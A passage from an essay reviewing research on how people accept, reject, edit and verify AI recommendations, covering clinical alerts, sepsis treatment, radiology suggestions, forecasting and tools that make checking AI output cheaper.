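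The review also supports the idea that checking improves decisions. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked more after a warning that the system could make errors, but a reminder that they were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. This partly fits the effort account, since a warning raises the number of errors a person expects to find. However, the reminder should also have increased checking, by raising the stakes.

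Romeo and Conti searched for studies of "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", so they could easily have missed studies of people who discard an AI's work and start again. Their review therefore can't show how common overreliance is compared with rejection. They also excluded conference papers, where much of the research on interfaces appears.

Even so, three of the experiments found no automation bias. In one, by Selten and colleagues, 124 police officers received recommendations on how to respond to incidents such as burglaries. According to the review, experts in these three experiments tended to follow advice that matched what they already thought and doubt advice that didn't. Romeo and Conti object that this can't explain why people sometimes rely on wrong advice despite their own reluctance, as the radiologists did. The pattern still suggests that the same person may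 accept one recommendation and reject the next, depending on whether they agree with it.

### Rejecting most of what the computer suggests

Hospital software provides the best-documented case of people rejecting advice in large numbers. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact dangerously with another, the prescribing system shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that many studies have found that prescribers often override such alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* counted 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them, although the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings.

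Most of these overrides were probably reasonable. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides by the 62 most frequent overriders to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. However, the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode because they expected those alerts to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't describe alerts in general.

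These doctors were in the opposite position to the clinicians with the eardrum images, who would have done best to accept everything because the AI was nearly always right. When only 7% of alerts are relevant, ignoring nearly all of them may be the best a busy doctor can do if finding the few important ones takes too long. The doctor will still miss those few, just as a clinician who always follows the eardrum AI will repeat its mistakes on 5% of images.

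Overridden alerts are weaker evidence that people redo the work, because the doctors had no finished work to throw away. An alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made. Overriding it leaves that decision in place and usually takes little effort, while accepting it means changing the prescription. The bank analyst, by contrast, can accept with a click but needs an afternoon to reject. In both situations people tend to choose the response that takes less effort, as the effort account predicts.

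### Following part of a recommendation

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that people don't always accept or reject an AI's recommendation as a whole. In the study, 24 intensive care clinicians treated simulated versions of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They mainly had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI trained on past patient records recommended a dose of each.

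Each clinician treated four patients, three of them with the AI's recommendation on screen, and explained their thinking aloud. They could start or increase, reduce or stop, or leave unchanged both fluids and vasopressors. The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients, so the study can measure how far clinicians followed the AI but not whether following it was the right decision.

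Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. They had usually settled confidently on a treatment before considering the recommendation, and some became less sure of their plan but carried it out anyway. Two clinicians always followed at least part of the AI's recommendation. Only three treated the recommendation as all-or-nothing, either adopting all of it or deciding alone. They adopted it in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they were unsure.

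The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they agreed with the AI on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both. One decided to start vasopressors as the AI recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another had no real objection to vasopressors but wanted to give fluids first and wait an hour or two to see if they worked. A third agreed with the AI's general assessment of a patient and was glad to use its exact dose.

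However, much of what an interface would count as acceptance was probably coincidence, because clinicians who didn't see the AI's recommendation chose the same treatment 33% of the time, compared with about 42% for those who saw it. Judging by what the clinicians said aloud, the AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions they made with it. In 12, they changed their whole decision to match the recommendation, and in the other 15, about a fifth of the total, they took up only some of it.

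Partial acceptance was easier here than it would be for many other results. Fluids and vasopressors are separate treatments, and clinicians in the study could decide on each. They were also experts who could form their own plan from the patient's data in a few minutes and combine it with the AI's advice. Partial acceptance is harder for a programmer who wants to keep half of a thousand-line code change, because they must first understand which half works without the other.

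### Two kinds of behaviour, or two buttons?

If Sivaraman and colleagues had given their clinicians only "accept" and "reject", most of the partly followed recommendations would probably have counted as rejections. The clinician who wanted to try fluids first would have looked the same as one who thought the recommendation was nonsense. An interface with two buttons records only two outcomes, however varied people's reasoning is, so researchers cannot conclude from its logs that people think in all-or-nothing terms.

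The usual measures in experiments have a similar weakness. According to Romeo and Conti, most studies of automation bias count how often people agree with wrong recommendations. Others count how often people switch completely to the AI's answer. Neither measure records partial acceptance. A finer measure is the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from their own first estimate towards the AI's. If the analyst first puts revenue at 100 million, sees the tool's figure of 200 million and settles on 150 million, the weight is 0.5. But an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half moved all the way and the rest did not move at all. To distinguish these, researchers have to look at individual decisions.

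The all-or-nothing pattern may also describe people's effort better than their opinions. A clinician can agree with a recommendation to varying degrees, but a user who faces a slow check still has to decide whether to start it. The emission experiment gives little sign that participants split into two camps. Those who spent more time on the task caught more wrong values, after the statistical model accounted for other differences, and Beck and colleagues saw few signs of people rushing or giving the same answer for every table. But participants could check most values without leaving the screen, and the effort account predicts that people will check under those conditions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a check takes as long as the work.

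People may also become more all-or-nothing as they get used to a tool. One clinician in the sepsis study said that an AI that agreed with 95% of their past decisions could run by itself at night, and "you don't have to wake up". Others expected to keep judging individual cases however well the AI had performed in trials. The study lasted a single session with a tool that nobody had used before, so it can't show who was right.

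A direct test would use a task where checking is slow, let people correct or keep parts of the result, and time every check. If people tend to either accept a result unchecked or redo the whole job, most times should be close to zero or close to the time the whole job takes, with few in between. The emission and eardrum studies recorded time but reported only averages or medians, which don't show whether the times fall into two groups. Neither study used a task that took hours to redo.

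## Does it help to let people accept, edit or refuse parts?

When people can accept, edit or refuse each part of a result, they can keep the correct parts even if others are wrong. In the ten-field example, a user who rejects every set containing an error redoes about eight fields for every wrong one (10 × 0.401 ÷ 0.5). A user who can correct single fields redoes only the wrong ones, so they have less reason to avoid looking for errors.

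However, the parts have to make sense on their own. Net debt is debt minus cash, so an analyst who corrects the debt figure but keeps the tool's net debt enters two numbers that contradict each other.

### Forms of partial acceptance

Some tools offer one item at a time, such as a word, a sentence or a value, which the user accepts or skips. Others produce a full draft. The user can do anything from changing one letter to deleting the whole draft, but has to decide where to look. Forecasting tools often give a number that the user can adjust, sometimes only within a limit.

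These designs differ in what happens to the parts that the user ignores:

| Form | Example | What happens to parts the user ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item suggestions | Grey text that continues a sentence | They stay out of the result |
| Editable draft | A prepared reply to a patient | They go out when the user presses "send" |
| Bounded adjustment | A forecast that a planner may move by up to 10 points | The tool's number stands |

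An inattentive user of the first kind of tool loses some help. With the other two, the same user accepts errors.

### Suggestions in chest X-ray reports

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested item-by-item suggestions with three radiologists. Each wrote reports on the same 50 chest X-rays twice, once with AI help and once without, in random order. The tool first proposed a list of findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the radiologist could adjust the list. As the radiologist typed, the tool proposed the next words in grey. The radiologist could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to discard them. The tool showed suggested words only when the model gave them a probability above 0.5.

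On average, the radiologists accepted 5.61 suggestions per report and rejected 4.21.

| Radiologist | Accepted per report | Rejected per report | Acceptance rate | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 8 years' experience | 6.38 | 3.32 | 68% | 72 s | 52 s | −27% |
| Resident, 4 years | 7.28 | 4.28 | 66% | 143 s | 127 s | −11% |
| Resident, 3 years | 2.70 | 5.25 | 41% | 134 s | 147 s | +9% |
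| All three | 5.61 | 4.21 | 59% | 114 s | 105 s | −8% |

Only the specialist's time saving was statistically significant. The overall saving of 8% was not (p = 0.08). The resident who accepted the fewest suggestions became slower, if anything, but still gave the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed.

Pellegrini and colleagues suggest that radiologists save more time when they accept more of the AI's suggestions, but their study had only three participants, too few to establish this. The two who accepted about two thirds of the suggestions saved very different amounts of time. Excluding the slowest adopter would have roughly doubled the average saving, so the average depends heavily on who took part. All three were fairly early in their careers, and the researchers note that senior radiologists may prefer to use AI only for a final check.

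The measured time probably also excludes some of the checking, because it covers only the period from the first keystroke to the last, not any time spent studying the image beforehand or rereading the report afterwards.

The researchers also report that the AI saved 18% of the writing time on long reports, while short ones took 13% longer, a difference that could be chance. They take this as a sign that the tool helps most with complex cases, but they sorted the reports by how long each had taken without AI, which can produce this pattern by itself. If a radiologist was interrupted during an unaided report, for example, that report would count as long and would probably go faster the second time, with or without AI. When the researchers sorted the X-rays by their findings instead, the largest saving (about 23%) came on images with a single finding, which gives little support to the idea that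 the AI helps more with complex cases.

The reports stayed about the same length, and their quality did not clearly change. The researchers measured quality with software that compared each report with the X-ray's original report in the public dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on the main findings scored 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording was slightly closer to the original reports with AI. No independent radiologist judged the reports, and the researchers counted accepted and rejected suggestions but did not check whether they were right. The 59% acceptance rate therefore can't show whether the radiologists told good suggestions from bad ones. They may have rejected many because they preferred their own wording.

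The study also compared the suggestions with working without AI, rather than with a full draft that radiologists could only accept or reject. It therefore shows that three radiologists could work with small units, but not that small units work better than large ones. One drawback was the number of decisions, about ten for a report of roughly 280 characters. Asked how to improve the tool, participants suggested that it offer a full draft when its confidence is high.

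### Drafts that doctors can rewrite

Hospitals have tried editable drafts on a larger scale. When a patient sends a message through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, which a doctor or nurse can send, edit or ignore. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a case where the doctor left the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another case, a 103-word draft became a 59-word reply.

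According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more text to look through.

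Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations concluded that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

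If most of an AI-drafted reply needs work, a doctor can write a new one more quickly than they can fix the draft. Being able to edit single words then makes little difference, and the doctor faces much the same choice as in an all-or-nothing interface.

Edits also don't prove that the doctor checked the content. A doctor who shortens the greeting and adds a friendly sentence may still have overlooked a wrong dose in the next paragraph. Usage logs record changes to tone and corrections to medical content in the same way.

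### Forecasts that people can adjust

The best-known experiments on partial control predate today's language models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied why people refuse to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $5. Some could use the model's forecasts only without changing them, while others could change them within limits. The second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

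| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could change the model's forecasts were much more willing to use them, and the size of the change allowed made little difference. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Such small changes can barely reduce errors that average 17.5 percentiles, so the option to edit seems mainly to have reassured people. The option had a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person, which suggests that people want some control over any advice they know to be imperfect.

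Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts did better than those who faced an all-or-nothing choice, but only because more of them used the model. Their changes did not improve its forecasts. In a third experiment, researchers first assigned each of 818 participants a method. Those who had to use the model unchanged made smaller errors than those who could adjust it freely. Participants then chose a method for a second round. Those who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. The model alone missed by 18.2. Because participants chose these methods themselves, the groups may have differed, but those randomly offered the limited option also did better than those offered free adjustment.

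Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that companies should avoid presenting an algorithm as an all-or-nothing choice. Their experiments support this as a remedy for underreliance, but provide less evidence about the verification cliff, because participants had no way to check a forecast. The participants also all worked with a model that outperformed them. If the option to edit reassures people, it could just as well lead them to accept a worse model.

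Limits on adjustment are also less attractive when people have information that the algorithm lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. In each company, software produced a forecast and planners adjusted it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

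A plausible reason is that planners made large changes when they had new information, such as a big order or a lost customer, and small ones when they merely disliked the number. A limit of a few percent would then have blocked the useful changes and allowed the harmful ones. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the study by Fildes and colleagues as a case where large adjustments may help. The right limit therefore depends on what the person knows. Participants predicting test scores were given the same nine facts as the model and had nothing to add, whereas a demand planner may have new information from a customer.

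More recent work with language models also finds that people like control and that their changes can make good advice worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one version, an AI adviser proposed trades, which players could change or ignore. In another, players could let the AI trade for them. Of the participants, 44% preferred the adviser and 19% preferred to have the AI trade. But the group's total gains rose significantly only when the AI could trade directly. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored them.

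Zhu and colleagues chose a game in which their AI outperformed people, and they warn that their finding may not hold elsewhere. The same interventions could improve results in a task where the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

### Why the option to edit doesn't make people check

A person who can edit a text may feel responsible for all of it, including parts they haven't examined. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reactive Writers* with people who wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a language model proposed a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to favour one side. Right after the task, they interviewed 19 of the writers while replaying each session, so that the writers could explain what they had thought when each suggestion appeared.

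Many of the writers stopped developing their own ideas as soon as a suggestion appeared, and started judging the suggestion instead. One explained that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. This fits the effort account, but the writers judged the suggestions fairly leniently. They often accepted a sentence because it did not contradict what they had planned to write, even if they would not have made the point themselves. Some also took polished prose as a sign of expertise.

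Writers could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, yet one of them said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggestions that criticized it, because none of them was wrong, and together they changed the direction of the essay. Accepting suggestions one at a time can make this kind of shift harder to notice, because no single decision requires the writer to consider the whole argument.

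Being able to edit made people feel safe. Writers told interviewers that they were in control because they could always change the text later. Like the participants who could move a forecast by 2 percentiles, they accepted the AI's output more readily because they could change it, whether or not they did.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 earlier writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. Writers who saw suggestions on a topic, such as mental health, were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Rejecting a suggestion therefore may not remove its influence. Some of this link probably arose because the model based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so a writer who mentioned mental health would have received more suggestions about it.

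An opinion piece has no correct answer, so these writers could not miss an error the way an analyst can miss a wrong revenue figure. The researchers also made the AI one-sided, used an older model and relied partly on people's memories of what they had been thinking. But the habit they describe, of keeping whatever seems acceptable, would be more dangerous in a bank, where a wrong revenue figure can seem acceptable.

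### Does editing work better than choosing?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and expressed the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A negative value means that the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together.

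| Kind of task | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, with an open answer such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks let people and AI contribute different things. A person can supply the idea for a text and leave the routine passages to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the final one.

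This explanation favours partial acceptance, because someone writing a text can keep two good paragraphs and replace a third, while someone choosing between "fake" and "genuine" cannot keep part of the answer. But Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether the answer was open or came from a fixed list. They did not compare different interfaces for the same task, or sort the experiments by whether participants could edit the AI's output.

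The contrast could also arise because AI had a larger lead over people in decision tasks. Working together brought a gain when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection found both outcomes with the same screens and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

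Newer data make this alternative more credible. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and checked samples of the agents' work. AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. If the same was true of the earlier experiments, collaboration would have looked better in creation tasks even if editing brought no benefit.

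Generative tools usually produce something a person can edit, but people working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone across the 171 results in *AutoAnalysis* that allow the comparison (g = −0.35). They did better in experiments that divided the work, for example by giving people and the AI separate subtasks. This finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance. At the bank, the tool could copy the headcount from the annual report while the analyst works out net debt, which takes more judgement.

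## Can checking be made cheap enough to be worth doing?

The option to correct single values helps the analyst only if they can find the wrong one quickly. A link from each value to its source shortens the search, but the analyst still has to read the line, decide whether it gives the figure the bank wants, and compare the two numbers.

A link to the source lets the user check a value that the tool copied from a document. If the tool calculated the value, there is no single line to link to, so the user needs to see the steps of the calculation. For a program, the quickest check may be to run it and look at the output.

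| Design | Work it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a claim to its evidence | Finding the right passage | Judging whether the passage supports the claim |
| Visible intermediate steps | Reconstructing how the tool got its result | Reading the steps and recognizing a wrong one |
| Immediate execution | Setting up and running a test | Choosing revealing inputs and noticing odd outputs |

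### Links from claims to evidence

Peer reviewers rarely have time to check whether the papers cited in a manuscript support its claims. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks this for them. It finds every sentence with a citation and works out which part of the sentence each citation should support. It then searches for the reference in scholarly databases, which can expose invented references, and downloads the paper if it finds a free copy. A language model reads the whole paper, picks out the passages relevant to the claim, and labels the claim "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information". The reviewer sees the manuscript next to the list of claims and can click a passage to open the cited paper at that place.

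The tool often fails to link a citation to the right passage. It found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where more papers are behind paywalls. In a separate test on biomedical papers, the tool's top three passages included the right one in 68% of cases. If the 35% and 68% rates held for the same papers, the tool would link only about one in four biomedical citations to the right passage.

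Links can save time even if some are wrong. Suppose the bank analyst takes half a minute to follow a link and, if it is wrong, another 2.5 minutes to search by hand as usual. If 30% of links are wrong, a check takes 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.25 minutes on average, half the time it takes without links. Links save time as long as more than one in five is right (0.5 ÷ 2.5). But this assumes that the analyst notices when a link is wrong. If the tool extracts the revenue of the wrong division and links to that same line, the numbers match and the analyst may become more confident in the wrong value.

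On eight manuscripts, Ref Verifier's labels matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the disagreements were on the cautious side, with the tool labelling claims "partially supported" that the annotator had labelled "supported". Eleven experienced reviewers who tried the tool found it useful, but they were reluctant to accept a "supported" label without looking at the evidence, and they said they would recheck a "not supported" one. Their caution was sensible with labels this unreliable, but it means they would still have to read the evidence the tool found for them. However, these were answers to a survey after a single manuscript, and people don't always act on their doubts. The eight manuscripts also contained few unsupported claims, so Mocan and colleagues could say little about how well the tool catches them.

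The largest measured time saving comes from an earlier system, *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020), built to speed up fact-checking at the International Energy Agency. Three experts there spend months checking every statistical claim in an annual report of more than 600 pages against the agency's data. To check the false claim "In 2017, global electricity demand grew by 2.5%" by hand, an expert has to find the right table among hundreds, pick the row and the years, and write a database query. Scrutinizer predicts the table, row and years from the claim's wording, and the expert confirms or corrects each prediction. The system then predicts a formula, here demand in 2017 divided by demand in 2016, minus one, and tries the possible combinations. None gives 2.5%, but one gives 3%, so the system suggests 3% as a correction. The expert can see and judge both the formula and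 the numbers used in it.

Seven of the agency's experts took part in a test, four using Scrutinizer and three using their usual spreadsheets and databases. In 20 minutes, those with Scrutinizer checked 23 claims on average (about 52 seconds each), and the others checked 7 (nearly 3 minutes each). The experts using Scrutinizer wrongly rejected a few correct claims, but a majority vote among any three of them was right on every claim.

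The test conditions favoured the system. Karagiannis and colleagues had trained it on all their previously checked claims, apparently including those in the test, and they picked test claims that used the ten most common formulas. They also simulated checking the whole report with a system that started with no training data. In the simulation, three checkers needed 1.7 weeks instead of 4.1, although the system's predictions were right only 47% of the time on average. Experts can reject a wrong prediction quickly, so even a mediocre system could help them. But the simulation used checking times from the test with seven people, so it can't confirm those times.

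### Showing the intermediate steps

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* tests whether people check a calculation better when they see it in parts. Kazemitabaar and colleagues first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Each answer contained 24 lines of code on average, and participants often lost track of the AI's assumptions. They used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct such assumptions.

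The researchers then built two alternatives. One of their test requests was for the five most highly rated Nivea products. The dataset lists several Nivea sub-brands, and the ratings need cleaning before a program can sort them. The AI overlooked both problems. In the stepwise system, the user first sees a small goal, such as selecting the brand's products, along with the AI's assumptions and what it plans to do about each. A user who notices that the AI will look only for the exact name "Nivea" can change this assumption. The system then writes and runs the code for this step, the user can open the resulting table, and the next step appears. The phasewise system covers the whole task in three phases. It shows the assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan, then all the code, and the user can edit each before going on.

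Eighteen people with data analysis experience each solved two tasks with each system and two with a conversational tool similar to ChatGPT. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help, and told participants that finding the mistakes was their job.

| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times participants reported a wrong result as finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
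| Tasks not solved within 15 minutes (of 36) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Participants felt more in control with the two new systems and found checking easier, though the difference in ease only just reached the researchers' threshold for significance. They were no faster, and the differences in how often they missed an error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The new systems also let people edit the code and ask questions about it in a side panel, which the conversational tool did not, so the steps may not account for all of the benefit.

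The feeling of control could therefore be misleading. One participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step, which is risky if the inspections weren't thorough. Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured how much control people felt they had, and left measuring their actual control to future work.

Smaller steps also created new work. When a participant changed an early step, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded later edits. Participants avoided some corrections for this reason, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small change. But steps that were too large left people with nothing to check. When the code went straight to the final answer, one participant said, "I guess I would need to trust in this case." Another added a step that displayed a few groups of data to check by hand.

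Intermediate steps matter most when an error could have arisen in several places. *VArify* deals with a chatbot that answers questions from a database of facts about food, chemicals and diseases, extracted automatically from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the chatbot misread the facts it retrieved, because it retrieved the wrong facts, or because the database contains a mistake. A link to the retrieved facts exposes only the first kind of error.

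The tool therefore lets users inspect these layers in stages. They see a summary of the evidence before the answer, and can then check the facts the chatbot retrieved, its database queries, and the sentences in the original papers. If they find a mistake, they can correct what the chatbot retrieved and have it answer again. In a simpler version with only a chat window and tables, the chatbot responded to "why is spinach good for gout?" by looking up gout but not spinach. Users could discover this only by noticing that spinach was missing from a table.

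Six people with experience in food science used the full tool. They traced some errors to the evidence or to how the chatbot had matched names, and used their own knowledge to recognize gaps in the database. But if the retrieved evidence lacked a fact that the user didn't know either, nothing on the screen could reveal the gap. This limit applies to any display of evidence. A link to the balance sheet lets the analyst check a debt figure in seconds, but it doesn't show that a note 80 pages later adds another loan.

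### Running the result to see what it does

Programmers can check code by reading it or by running it, and running it often takes more preparation. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that runs AI-written code immediately and shows the resulting values beside each line.

One of their tasks was to write a function that finds the most common pair of letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically. The AI offers five versions. When the user clicks on one, the editor inserts it and runs it on a test string. The values beside the code show that two pairs have the same count and that the function returns the wrong one. The user can then try another version or edit this one, and the values update immediately. In an ordinary editor, the user would have to add commands that print the values, run the program, work out which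 line produced which output, and repeat this for the next version.

Of the seventeen participants, eight had the live values and nine had an ordinary "run" button. They had ten minutes for each task. None of the five versions in the letter-pair task was correct, and two of the five were correct in the other main task, which asked for statistics from a table of dogs.

| | Live values (8 people) | "Run" button (9 people) |
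|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong code, letter pairs | 0 | 3 |
| Ran out of time before finishing the check, dog data | 0 | 3 |
| Time spent in the panel of suggestions, letter pairs | 25% | 37% |
| Time spent in the panel of suggestions, dog data | 14% | 30% |

(The times are medians, and only the difference for the dog data was statistically significant.)

Ferdowsi and colleagues classify the three people who accepted wrong code as overreliant. One of them never ran the code, and another trusted an incorrect comment that the code sorted ties alphabetically. They classify the three who ran out of time as underreliant, because they didn't use the AI's help. But these three had tried to compare the suggestions and had rejected none of them. They found the comparison too laborious, and one said, "I forgot which ones looked decent."

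The researchers conclude that live values reduce both kinds of failure, but their numbers are too small to show this. If three failures fell on 17 people at random, all three would land in the same group about 21% of the time. The evidence looks stronger when counted by person. Five people account for the six failures, all in the group of nine, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. However, nobody planned to count this way, and doing so combines two rather different failures.

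Participants' behavior supports the conclusion better than the failure counts do. Five of the eight with live values found the tie by looking at intermediate values, but only one of the others did. On the dog data, participants with live values also reported less mental effort and much less frustration. They were not significantly faster in either task.

Live values reveal errors only on the inputs the user tries. The researchers supplied a test string that contained a tie. On a string without a tie, the wrong code would have returned the right answer and the display would have shown nothing unusual. Participants seemed aware of this, since they read the code more closely when it had to work for any string than when it had to process one table of dogs. Live values also add little when the output already makes errors obvious. In an extra task where participants drew a chart, the two groups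 spent about the same share of their time in the panel, probably because participants could see the effect of each line in the chart.

Ferdowsi and colleagues point out that users still need a complete program that runs, a set of test cases, and the patience to look through a possibly long list of values. Their tasks were short and self-contained, but a thousand-line code change rarely runs by itself. Users also can't try out a result with lasting effects, such as a payment, without a safe copy to test it on.

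### Letting people choose the evidence

The same evidence can be easy for one person to judge and useless to another. Spatial biologists, who study where different cells lie in a tissue, use software to draw a boundary around every cell in an image. These boundaries usually have no answer key, so researchers check them by laying them over the image. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, 2026) watched ten spatial biologists each spend about an hour analyzing their own data with Claude Science, Anthropic's AI system for running such analyses.

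The system provided explanations, code and, in nearly every session, comments from a second AI model that looked for errors. All ten researchers still inspected images to judge its work. Biologists often need to zoom in on a cell and switch markers on and off, but none of the 75 visualizations the system produced was interactive. Four of the researchers opened the data in napari, an image viewer they already knew. One spent 24 minutes getting a usable view after a failed first attempt. Checking cell boundaries in a viewer is routine for these researchers, but here much of the effort went into getting the evidence into a form they could judge. The study recorded what people inspected but not whether they found the errors, so it can't show how well the images worked.

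*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide what to check in an analysis by an AI agent. Chen, Tong and colleagues interviewed seven people who regularly used AI for data analysis, and some said they looked at intermediate output only if the result seemed wrong. In MUSE, a second AI system asks the user what they want to confirm, suggests ways to test it, and writes a short program that runs the test on the agent's data. For example, after the agent merges two customer lists, the user could ask for a test that no customer appears twice. The user needs an idea of what might go wrong, but doesn't need to be able to write the test.

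In an experiment with 15 people in three groups, the group using MUSE finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than the other two. They also felt more confident in their results, which is only an advantage if the results are right. MUSE also summarizes the agent's work and warns about suspicious steps, so the time saved may have little to do with the tests. And since an AI writes the tests, users who can't read the code have to trust that the tests check what they asked for.

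### When do explanations make checking easier?

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested when it helps to highlight the words that influenced an AI's answer. They had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted for and against it.

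The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. To measure how hard each one was, they had participants classify some of the biographies without AI and calculated

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, the difficulty is 0. If the answers are spread evenly over the five professions, a is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. Zhang and colleagues called a biography easy if its difficulty was below 0.25, which means that more than 80% of people agreed. They called it hard if fewer than 60% did.

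On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). Wrong predictions misled people on easy biographies too, with or without highlights.

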